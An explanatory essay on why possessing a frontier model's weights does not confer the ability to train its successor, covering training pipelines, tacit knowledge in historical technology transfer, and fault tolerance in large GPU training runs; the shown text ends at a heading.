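# Why Having a Frontier Model's Weights Does Not Give the Ability to Train the Next One

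## What does a weight file contain, and what was needed to make it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), adds one of those tokens to the text, and repeats. The computation passes through many layers of simple units that loosely resemble neurons, and the result depends on the strengths of the connections between them. These strengths are numbers called weights. To set them, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each token, and uses an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

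A model's finished weights fit in a file, and anyone with a copy has most of what it takes to use the model. Some companies publish their weights, making the model "open-weight", while others guard them. Producing the file is a much larger undertaking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which pays for data, specialised staff and compute (the processing power used to train and run a model).

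A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Someone who obtains its weights can run it immediately and can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. The open question is whether they could build its successor.

### The file

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good example. It is an old model, but Meta published the weights along with *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a long account by its Llama Team of how they made them. Developers of the most capable models seldom disclose that much.

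Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. (Meta tells people to expect a download of about 750GB, which is the same size in binary gigabytes of 2<sup>30</sup> bytes.) A server with eight H100s, the chips Meta trained on, can't hold them in memory, because each chip has only 80 gigabytes, for a total of 640. Meta therefore also made a version with one byte per weight. *Introducing Llama 3.1*, by the software developer Willison, quotes Meta's explanation that this lets the model run on a single server. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the few lines of commands for serving it with off-the-shelf software beside the download.

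Inside, the file is a long list of tables of numbers, and the dimensions of the tables give away most of the model's structure. Llama 3.1 405B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, with 126 near-identical layers. The published dimensions are enough to rebuild the count:

- Each layer has a feed-forward block of three tables, each 16,384 by 53,248, or 2.62 billion weights in all.
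- Each layer also has an attention block, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens: two tables of 16,384 by 16,384 and two of 16,384 by 1,024, or 0.57 billion weights.
- The 126 layers together come to 401.6 billion.
- Two more tables, one at each end of the model, link the 128,000 tokens of its vocabulary to the layers and add 4.2 billion.

The total is 405.8 billion parameters. Someone with the file but not the paper could work out most of the design by counting the repeating groups and reading off the widths, but a few choices would not show. The width of 1,024 fits eight attention heads of 128 numbers each, which is correct, but it also fits four heads of 256. The tables also don't record which mathematical function the units apply, or the constant (500,000 in this model) in the formula that encodes the order of the tokens. Published weights normally come with a small settings file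 that supplies these details. A thief without it would have to try the likely values.

The policy research organisation RAND (2024) judged that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quickly written blog post, goes a little further, saying that the weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". That seems right for a conventional design like Llama's, but a model with several unpublished structural features would take more guessing.

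### How the team made it

The Llama Team began by collecting web pages, extracting the text, removing duplicates, and using small classifier models to pick out the better material. They settled on a mix of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. They trained the flagship model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

Before committing to the large run they made many small ones. The aim was to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts from cheap runs how an expensive one will turn out. The team trained models of 40 million to 16 billion weights on budgets between 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, found the best model size at each budget, and fitted a curve of the form

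$$N^{*}(C) = A\,C^{\alpha}$$

where *C* is the compute budget and *N*\* the number of training tokens that makes the best use of it. Extrapolating to their real budget of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four thousand times the largest small run, they got a model of 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens, and built something close to that.

The printed formula does not reproduce the team's answer. With the paper's constants, α = 0.53 and *A* = 0.29, it gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, and ordinary rounding of the constants does not explain the gap. An exponent of about 0.538 would, so perhaps someone cut off the third decimal. The team had the fitted curves and didn't need the printed formula, but someone working from the paper alone would get an estimate more than a third too low.

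Pre-training came next, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It takes roughly six operations per weight per token, which gives the total of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). The team used up to 16,384 H100s, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that speed, pre-training would take about 67 days without interruption, but runs like this do stop because the chips work in step and the failure of one may force the whole job to restart.

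The run followed a written schedule. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, rose for 8,000 steps to 8 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and then fell to a hundredth of that over 1.2 million steps. The batch, the amount of text processed before each adjustment, grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens. Meta's team also intervened during the run, raising the share of non-English text and mathematics, adding more recent web pages, and cutting back subsets of the data they had come to consider poor. Late in the run, they lengthened the passages the model could handle from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages. Finally, they lowered the learning rate to zero and averaged several saved copies of the weights. The pre-trained file that Meta published is this average, so it does not correspond to any single moment of the run.

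After pre-training, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, which covers all the training that comes later, addresses this. The Llama Team did six rounds. In each round, human annotators compared pairs of answers and sometimes edited the better one, and the team trained a second model to predict their preferences. The latest version of Llama then wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the team kept the best according to the second model's scores and trained Llama on those. Finally, they trained Llama directly on the newest human comparisons.

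This part of the example is the most dated. Meta's team avoided the more complex forms of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well) because they found them less stable and harder to scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Anyone building a frontier model today faces a longer and less settled post-training stage than Meta did in 2024.

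The team evaluated its work throughout. They used tests to choose between data filters, and each time they increased the passage length, they checked that the model had recovered its earlier performance on short texts before moving on. After the last round, they compared the finished model with its competitors.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller model of 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, with 47 days for pre-training and 9 for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $2.75 million. This excludes the cost of finding the recipe (the written-down choices of a training run, such as structure, data mix and settings), which the team had already worked out on models of 7 billion weights or fewer.

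### What stays behind

Almost none of this is in the weight file. The missing items fall into three kinds, according to how someone else could obtain them. Some are written down as data, code or documents, which a thief who reaches more than the weights can copy. Others are physical. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and personal contact and have not fully written down, or cannot.

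| Item | In the weight file? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The learned numbers | Yes | Written down |
| The model's structure | Mostly | Written down |
| Training data, and the code that cleaned and mixed it | No | Written down |
| Training code | No | Written down |
| Optimiser state | No | Written down |
| Settings and schedule | No | Written down |
| Test suites | No | Written down |
| Results of past experiments, including failures | No | Written down where someone kept records, otherwise tacit |
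| Chips, network, storage and power supply | No | Physical |
| The skill and judgement of the people | No | Tacit |

The weight file is too small to contain the training data. At the 3.94 characters per token that the Llama Team measured on English text, 15.6 trillion tokens come to around 60 terabytes, about 75 times the size of the weights. A model can recite some passages from its training text, but nobody could recover the whole corpus from it. The raw data is easier to get than the cleaned version, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND points out.

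The optimiser state matters much less. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps two running averages for each weight, so its state holds twice as many numbers as the model. Developers save this state so they can resume an interrupted run exactly where it stopped, but a new model normally starts with a blank one.

The right training settings for a finished model may be wrong for the next. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel for a single step of post-training, and explain that the theory of post-training is too undeveloped to avoid such searches for each new base model. A copied schedule would help someone rebuild the same model, but would only be a starting point for training its successor.

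The *Olmo 3* release shows how much of the table can be published as files. It is fully open, meaning that its makers published the data, the training, data-processing and evaluation code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. Most open-weight releases include far less. *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on an earlier open model, lists the data, code and logs of Jamba and Qwen1.5 as unavailable. JetMoE's makers described their data mix but did not release it, and OpenMoE's makers published their code and the scripts for recreating their data, but no logs. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model therefore usually has the weights, the architecture and perhaps a paper.

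A thief may get more than the weights. The policy researcher Toner (2026) warned the US Senate Judiciary Committee that cyber intrusions and insiders expose training datasets and algorithmic secrets as well as models, and Banerjee thinks an attacker able to steal the weights has probably taken many of those secrets too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to believe this. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while its methods are scattered across developers' hard drives, internal documents and chat channels. The need to obtain written-down material is therefore a weak barrier to such an intruder, though not a negligible one. A complete custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and the RAND researchers consider large, complex systems harder to steal than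 a compact idea.

An intruder cannot take the hardware, so anyone who wants the equivalent has to build or rent it. Meta's cluster had 24,000 GPUs (chips such as the H100) in one data-centre building, with 240 petabytes of storage across 7,500 servers. Its power draw could swing by tens of megawatts in an instant when all the chips paused together.

Training infrastructure includes physical chips and switches, the software that runs them, and the skill of operating the whole system. The software can be copied, including Meta's job scheduler, its file system, and its modified version of Nvidia's library for moving data between chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows where skill is needed, in its account of chips that keep working but slowly. One such chip can hold back thousands of others, and the problem often looks like slow communication. The team wrote a tool that ranks the chips most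 likely to be at fault, then people investigated the top few and usually found the cause. A thief could take the tool, but not the team's knowledge of how to read its output and what to try when none of the top few chips was at fault.

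## What is tacit knowledge, and how has it slowed the copying of other technologies?

Meta's engineers could write a program to rank suspect chips, but knowing what to do with the ranking took skill. Sociologists have studied skills like this for more than fifty years, mostly in physics laboratories and weapons programmes, to learn why one competent group often can't repeat another's work even when it has the other group's papers. The cases below aren't about training a model, but they are useful because in each one somebody tried to copy a difficult technology from documents, and a researcher later asked the people involved what had gone wrong.

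### What the term means

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and wrote there in the mid-twentieth century. He observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people who ride a bicycle can't say how they stay upright. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Dennis connects the idea to Polanyi's politics. Polanyi feared that states, especially Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, were destroying the freedom of science. If science depended on knowledge too personal for any state to possess, that was a reason to leave scientists in charge of it.

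The sociologist Harry Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that he had never heard of Polanyi when he submitted his first paper, and that he put "tacit knowledge" in its subtitle only because a referee told him that was his subject. Polanyi was interested in what an individual knows, while Collins wanted to know how an ability spreads from one group to another, which is also what matters to someone trying to copy a technology.

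In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided the subject according to what stops people from writing the knowledge down:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. It stays unspoken for ordinary reasons. The holder may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the learner needs to hear it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks people could in principle explain this too.
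- Collective tacit knowledge depends on taking part in a society or a trade. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the people who make and eat bread. Collins sees no way, from what we know now, to write this kind down.

Collins adds that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who always has to spend time with someone who knows. They differ in how long they can hold a copier back. A relational secret stops being a barrier once one person publishes it, but nobody can publish a collective ability.

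### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, which it had kept secret for two years. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser ran on carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Everyone else had failed to get above about half that pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

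Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how other laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, by asking each for the names of others. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a search of grant applications and a citation search found no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited the study because it was easy to tell whether one worked. A working laser produced a beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

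Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that built one after the Canadians did so by learning from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, somebody had gone to work at another laboratory for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

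Collins explained one of the reasons much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser works by discharging a large capacitor through the gas in a pulse too short for an arc to form. Inductance, the tendency of a wire to resist a sudden change in current, slows the pulse, and a longer wire has more of it. A circuit diagram shows a line from the capacitor to the top electrode but not how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally leave the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode that was too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, even if they didn't know why it had to be there.

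Builders also lost time on things that didn't matter. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

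Some of the difficulty came from reticence, because the British universities saw each other as competitors. Scientists let visitors in and answered their questions but didn't volunteer anything, and a visitor who didn't know what mattered wouldn't ask about it. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Collins later called this kind of knowledge relational, and has since said that it made up much of what the laser builders were missing.

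This knowledge was eventually written down in an article on the laser that included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that set out to follow the article first telephoned the people who wrote it, and changed the electrode material as a result.

Collins allows that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without any contact. He notes that one British and one French group built a more complicated version no more than six months after the Canadians built theirs. He also says that a new field of experimental physics probably suits his argument unusually well.

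### Measuring sapphire

A sapphire crystal rings when something sets it vibrating, and physicists describe how slowly the ringing dies away with a number called the quality factor, or Q. If the crystal vibrates at frequency *f*, and the vibration takes a time τ to fall to 37% of its original size, then

$$Q = \pi f \tau$$

For about twenty years, a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported values of Q as high as 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> at room temperature. Their crystals vibrated around 40,000 times a second, so even at a Q of 10<sup>8</sup> the ringing takes about 13 minutes to fall to 37% of its starting amplitude. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors needed a high-Q material for the mirrors. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 none got above about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup>.

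Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how the Glasgow group eventually succeeded in measuring the Q of sapphire. The experimenter hangs the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum, sets it ringing, and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. Any energy that leaks out through the thread, its clamp or the remaining air lowers the measured Q, and very little can raise it falsely. A group that measures a low Q therefore can't easily tell whether the crystal is poor or its technique is.

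In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with twenty different arrangements of the thread, never getting above about 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists kept going because they had watched him work and believed him. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and in mid-June, after the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, they measured a Q above 10<sup>8</sup>. By September, a member of the group had repeated the result at Stanford without any Russians present.

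The Glasgow group thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a value if several runs in a row gave it, whereas Chekhov would spend days changing the set-up by tiny amounts before he believed it. He also halved the time spent pumping out the air, because most of what he wanted to learn didn't need the best vacuum, and he hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to drain energy from it.

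Braginsky's team had published some of this. Their 1985 book included a drawing of a crystal on a short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic. They had also written that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but words can't convey exactly how much fat to use. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method, found that it worked only with some people's skin, and began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used.

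Collins holds tacit knowledge only partly responsible for the twenty-year delay. The Cold War had kept Russian and Western physicists apart, some Western scientists doubted the results, and others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, a possibility the Russians did not deny. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported repeating the measurement independently, with a different kind of thread. Still, the case shows fairly clearly how much contact helped. The Glasgow group succeeded about a year after the first visit, with three weeks of working side by side.

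Collins ends by suggesting that experimenters report how many attempts a result first took and how many it takes them now, because someone who expects the result to be easy to repeat will give up too soon.

### Nuclear weapons and the idea of losing know-how

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if tacit knowledge exists only in people, it can be lost when they die. If weapons design stopped for perhaps two generations and no apprentices were trained, the textbook physics would survive, but anyone starting again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

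*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) sets out three kinds of evidence in full. One is the wartime history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Its founders thought the physics was nearly complete and planned for 43 people, including the secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000, mainly because practical problems that had looked simple turned out to be difficult.

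MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. By then the designers had computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. They said the programs left things out and it took experience to know which results to trust. Younger designers asked older ones to check their output. A new recruit needed about five years to become useful, and one interviewee estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic".

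The third kind of evidence is how long other countries took to copy the atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also first tried to copy the American bomb, on which several British scientists had worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the summer of 1995, that the British effort also took longer than the original project and produced a significantly different design.

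These durations are weaker evidence than they look. The Soviet and British programmes had to produce their own nuclear material, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken, and MacKenzie gives no estimate. He also suggests that the designers may have had a motive for stressing the need for experience, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and it helped their case. However, the few who favoured a ban agreed about the role of judgement. Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less in moving from atomic to hydrogen bombs. Four countries are known to have made that step after the United States, and three of them did it faster than the Americans had.

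Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, tested the question more directly in the 1960s with its secret Nth Country Experiment. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory picked three physicists with new doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, which counts against the view that only people who have served an apprenticeship can design a bomb. But Livermore asked for a design on paper, and much of the difficulty that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe came in turning designs into objects. MacKenzie also concedes that his interviewees worked on sophisticated weapons, and that a simple one may need less experience.

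Copiers also have the advantage of knowing that the technology is possible. During the Second World War, French, German and Soviet physicists were less confident than the British and Americans that an atomic bomb was feasible, and the Soviet programme became an all-out effort only in 1945, after the American bomb had worked.

Know-how can also be built into equipment. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually had to find someone trained by its inventor at Berkeley. Today companies sell accelerators for industrial use. Dennis tells a similar story about PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to do it, but now laboratories buy a machine that does it.

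Buying equipment does not always bring the ability to use it. Iraq's nuclear programme of the 1970s and 1980s had money, foreign equipment and a thorough collection of the published literature, but it had not succeeded by 1991. A shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons, along with an Israeli air raid on its reactor. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will make it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. That fits the history better than the claim that know-how can't be copied at all.

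### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The laser builders went wrong because their diagram left out a length. Someone who copies a training program gets every setting in it, including any whose importance the original team never noticed. This is the biggest difference between software and the cases above, and it removes many of the problems that defeated people who worked from papers. For instance, the printed scaling formula that misleads readers of Meta's paper would presumably not mislead someone who had the team's own files.

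Training runs also leave better records than laboratory work did. The Glasgow physicists had to ask the Moscow group to check a notebook, whereas the *Olmo 3* team put its training logs online. But a log can show that somebody changed the data mix on a certain day without showing which alternatives they considered or what made them uneasy about the old mix.

Model training is also like the sapphire measurement in that a fault can go unnoticed. A faulty laser obviously doesn't work, but a faulty training run often still produces a model, only a worse one than it should have been. Its developers may think it is the best they can get from their data and chips. The Glasgow group made the same mistake when they accepted a value that had come up several times. Having a frontier model's weights helps a little, because the holder can run the model and see what is achievable. But nobody can tell from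 the weights how many runs failed before that one, or how long it is worth continuing to try.

The physicists made up for missing knowledge by trying repeatedly, and they could test twenty arrangements of a thread in three weeks. AI developers do the same with small models, but a leading system costs so much to develop that nobody can afford many attempts at full size. The knowledge that comes only from very large runs is therefore the most expensive to rediscover.

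Copying the code also does not provide the cluster or the people who know how it behaves. The weapons designers are probably the closest parallel. Their large programs encoded decades of work, but they still relied on senior colleagues to say which results to believe. The Llama Team made similar judgements when it decided during the run that some of its data was poor. The older studies cannot show how much of this knowledge is relational, so that an insider (or perhaps a language model) could write it down, and how much is collective. Their subjects were also unusually isolated by military secrecy or the Cold War, and know-how should spread faster where skilled staff change employers freely.

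These cases probably overstate how hard copying usually is, because a device that everyone copied easily from the manual would have given sociologists little to write about.

However, the groups in these cases were all trying to reproduce something that already existed, while someone with a frontier model's weights already has the existing model. One of the British laboratories gave up on building a TEA laser and bought one from a Canadian firm. This was a good solution for an experiment that only needed the beam, but it didn't teach anybody to build lasers. Someone with the weights is in much the same position, but wants to build the next model.

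When the United States founded the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. They wanted to make weapons completely different from the existing ones, and Dennis recounts that their first two tests failed. One did not knock down the tower that held the device. By the late 1980s, according to one of the people MacKenzie interviewed, Livermore had about forty experienced designers and Los Alamos had thirty.

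## Why is it hard to keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips?

Pre-training a large model is a single calculation that runs in steps across thousands of chips. In each step, every chip processes a small share of the data and helps compute a gradient, which indicates how to adjust each weight. The chips then add their gradients together, and every copy of the model makes the same adjustment before the next step begins. This exchange is a collective operation, in which many chips send or combine data at once, and no chip can finish it until all the others have done their part.

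*Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four chips passing data around a ring. If the first is slow, the second has to wait for it, which delays the third and then the fourth, and all four finish late. The paper's tracing system runs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, where a stalled data exchange can freeze a whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds. The usual communication software fixes the list of participating chips when the job starts, so it can't continue without a chip that fails, and all of them have to be restarted.

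### Saving and restarting

Developers save checkpoints at intervals so they can restart the run after a failure. Each checkpoint holds the weights, the optimiser state, the random-number seeds and the run's position in the training data. To restart, they load the latest checkpoint on every machine, and the chips repeat the work they had done since it was saved.

*MoFa* (AIH Training Team, 2025) describes three levels of restart. If a program crashes, the software restarts it on the same machines. If a machine breaks, the scheduler replaces it. If the cause of the failure is unknown, the scheduler reassigns every machine.

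A failed machine can be replaced quickly only if a healthy spare is available. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the team training the open model K2 on 480 GPUs had hardware problems almost every week and kept four spare servers in addition to the sixty in use. A larger operator can keep a smaller share of its servers idle. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust that uses past records to estimate each machine's daily chance of failing, then keeps enough spares to cover failures on 99% of days. For 1,024 servers, that meant four spares.

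Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. Suppose a save takes time δ, failures come on average every *M*, and the run saves every *T*. The share of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the cost of repeated work, since a failure falls on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

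$$T_{\text{opt}} = \sqrt{2\,\delta M}$$

This is the Young-Daly interval. Young published it in 1974, and Daly later refined it to account for recovery time (*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction*, 2013).

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives figures for a real run. Lablup, which makes scheduling software, helped operate a cluster of 504 GPUs on which the Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. A save took about 18 seconds and the run failed every 56.2 hours on average, so the best interval between saves was about 45 minutes. For most of the run the actual interval was 133.5 minutes. By the formula, saving and redoing lost work therefore took 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%.

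The formula leaves out storage, which may be part of the reason. The cluster's stored files grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints. Saving checkpoints three times as often without deleting old ones would have nearly filled the 2,252-terabyte system.

It also assumes that somebody notices a failure immediately. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) shows that when errors take a long time to detect, the best interval is at least as long as the detection delay, because a checkpoint saved between an error and its detection would contain the error.

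Wan and colleagues' system, ByteRobust, copies the training state into the memory of other machines when the network is idle. This pauses the GPUs for only a few hundredths of a second, so the system can save at every step. The run still loses time while a failure is noticed, the machine responsible is found and training restarts.

### How often large runs stop

A single server is fairly reliable, but a run that uses thousands of them is interrupted often. During 54 days of Llama 3's pre-training on 16,384 GPUs (2,048 eight-GPU servers), Meta's team counted 419 unplanned interruptions. That is about one every three hours, although a given server stopped the run only about once every nine months on average. *TrainMover* (2024) and Wan and colleagues' paper give a figure of about 2.7 hours between failures for Llama 3, which evidently also includes 47 planned interruptions.

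Even so, the Llama team kept effective training time, the share of clock time in which the cluster makes progress, above 90%. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% to 97% for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. That job had 678 unplanned interruptions, or 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3.

Older runs were less reliable. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives more than 40 interruptions in two weeks for OPT, an earlier Meta model trained on 992 GPUs. The last column of this table divides each run's stops by its number of servers, assuming eight GPUs in each:

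| Run | GPUs | Time between unplanned stops | Stops per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 992 | 8 hours | 23 |
| Solar Open | 480 | 56 hours | 7 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 3.8 |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 2.3 |
| ByteDance's three-month run | 9,600 | 14 hours | 1.4 |

The teams didn't all count the same things. ByteDance counted only the stops that ByteRobust's main mechanisms resolved, so its figure is probably too low, and some of Solar Open's stops were operators ending a session. Still, the differences between the figures are large, and the bigger clusters did not have more failures per server.

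Salpekar and colleagues credit part of Meta's improvement to fixing specific faults and removing misbehaving GPUs quickly. Faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause of interruptions but is now fourth, at 7.4%, and GPU memory is first, at 22.9%. Devices on a server's internal connections, which had caused almost no trouble before, are second, at 18%. Many of those failures came from a firmware bug that locked storage drives into read-only mode. A team that learned to run one generation of cluster therefore has to relearn some of that work for the next.

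### From 32,000 GPUs to 100,000

Restarting the whole run after a failure works well enough at 32,000 GPUs, where Meta loses 3% to 5% of its time. At 100,000 GPUs, according to Salpekar and colleagues, something fails every 18 minutes and a full restart takes 10 minutes.

They measured where the 10 minutes go. Getting replacement machines can take up to five minutes, though spares shorten this a lot. Opening the connections between GPUs takes 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000, even with Meta's own faster version of Nvidia's library. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and fetch the first batches of data. The time for the remaining work, such as loading the checkpoint, hardly grows with the size of the cluster.

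Losing 10 minutes out of every 18 leaves an effective training time of (18 − 10)/18, or 44%. The true figure would be lower, because this calculation ignores the steps that the chips must repeat. Meta's system writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, about 33 minutes of training. With random failures every 18 minutes, a run would reach the next checkpoint only about one time in six, so a run that restarted everything after each failure would have to save much more often.

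Salpekar and colleagues' solution is to restart only part of the cluster. It works like this:

1. The software divides about 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, called replicas. Each replica sits within one building, holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. At the end of a step, GPUs in the same position in each replica add their gradients together.
2. When a GPU fails, its counterparts in the other replicas wait 60 seconds and then treat it as dead.
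3. The failed GPU may have exchanged data with some replicas and not with others. A lead GPU in each surviving replica therefore checks whether all the GPUs in that replica completed the exchange. If they did, the replica applies the update and moves on. Otherwise it discards its gradients and repeats the step.
4. The survivors reconnect without the damaged replica and continue with 11. With Nvidia's library, in which the GPUs control the communication, Meta's earlier prototype had to reboot every machine to do this. The new version gives the decisions to the servers' ordinary processors and leaves the GPUs to move the data.
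5. Meanwhile, the scheduler replaces the broken server, and the damaged replica restarts by itself. This takes about ten minutes.
6. Suppose the healthy replicas are about to train step 100 when the repaired one returns. It copies their state as of the end of step 99 directly from their servers while they train, and then contributes a gradient of zero. Adding zero changes nothing, so every replica receives the same total, makes the same update and starts step 101 together.

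Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the capacity lost at each failure, but every replica has to store the whole model and optimiser state. The team settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

They tested the design once at full size, by deliberately shutting down a replica. They put the total stall at about three minutes. If the run stops for three minutes and works at eleven-twelfths of its speed for the other seven, the effective training time is

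$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.) The three-minute figure is also a little optimistic. In the test, the cluster took about three minutes to deal with the failure, and the returning replica then delayed the others by another 100 seconds. A bug and a feature that smooths sudden changes in power use caused half of the first delay. The team later fixed the bug and found a way around the other delay, but had not repeated the test. With the measured times, the result is closer to 72%.

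The figure of one failure every 18 minutes matters more to the argument, and Salpekar and colleagues don't explain it. Their introduction calls it an estimate, but a later passage attributes it to production data. At the rate seen in their 32,000-GPU job, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 12,500 servers would stop about 29 times a day, or every 50 minutes. A failure every 18 minutes is nearly three times that rate. New equipment and a network that spans several buildings might explain the difference, but that is a guess. Lablup cites another estimate, by Erben and colleagues, of one failure about every 30 minutes at this size. If the true figure were 50 minutes, restarting everything would already give 80%, and the new design would raise that to about 93%. The new design would still be worth having, but the old method would be workable.

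Letting replicas drop out also means that some steps train on less data, which might harm the model. The team tested this on 256 GPUs with much smaller models, removing up to three replicas at a time. The loss fluctuated for a while but ended up indistinguishable from the loss in normal training. They acknowledge that extrapolating from this to full scale is questionable.

### Faults that raise no error

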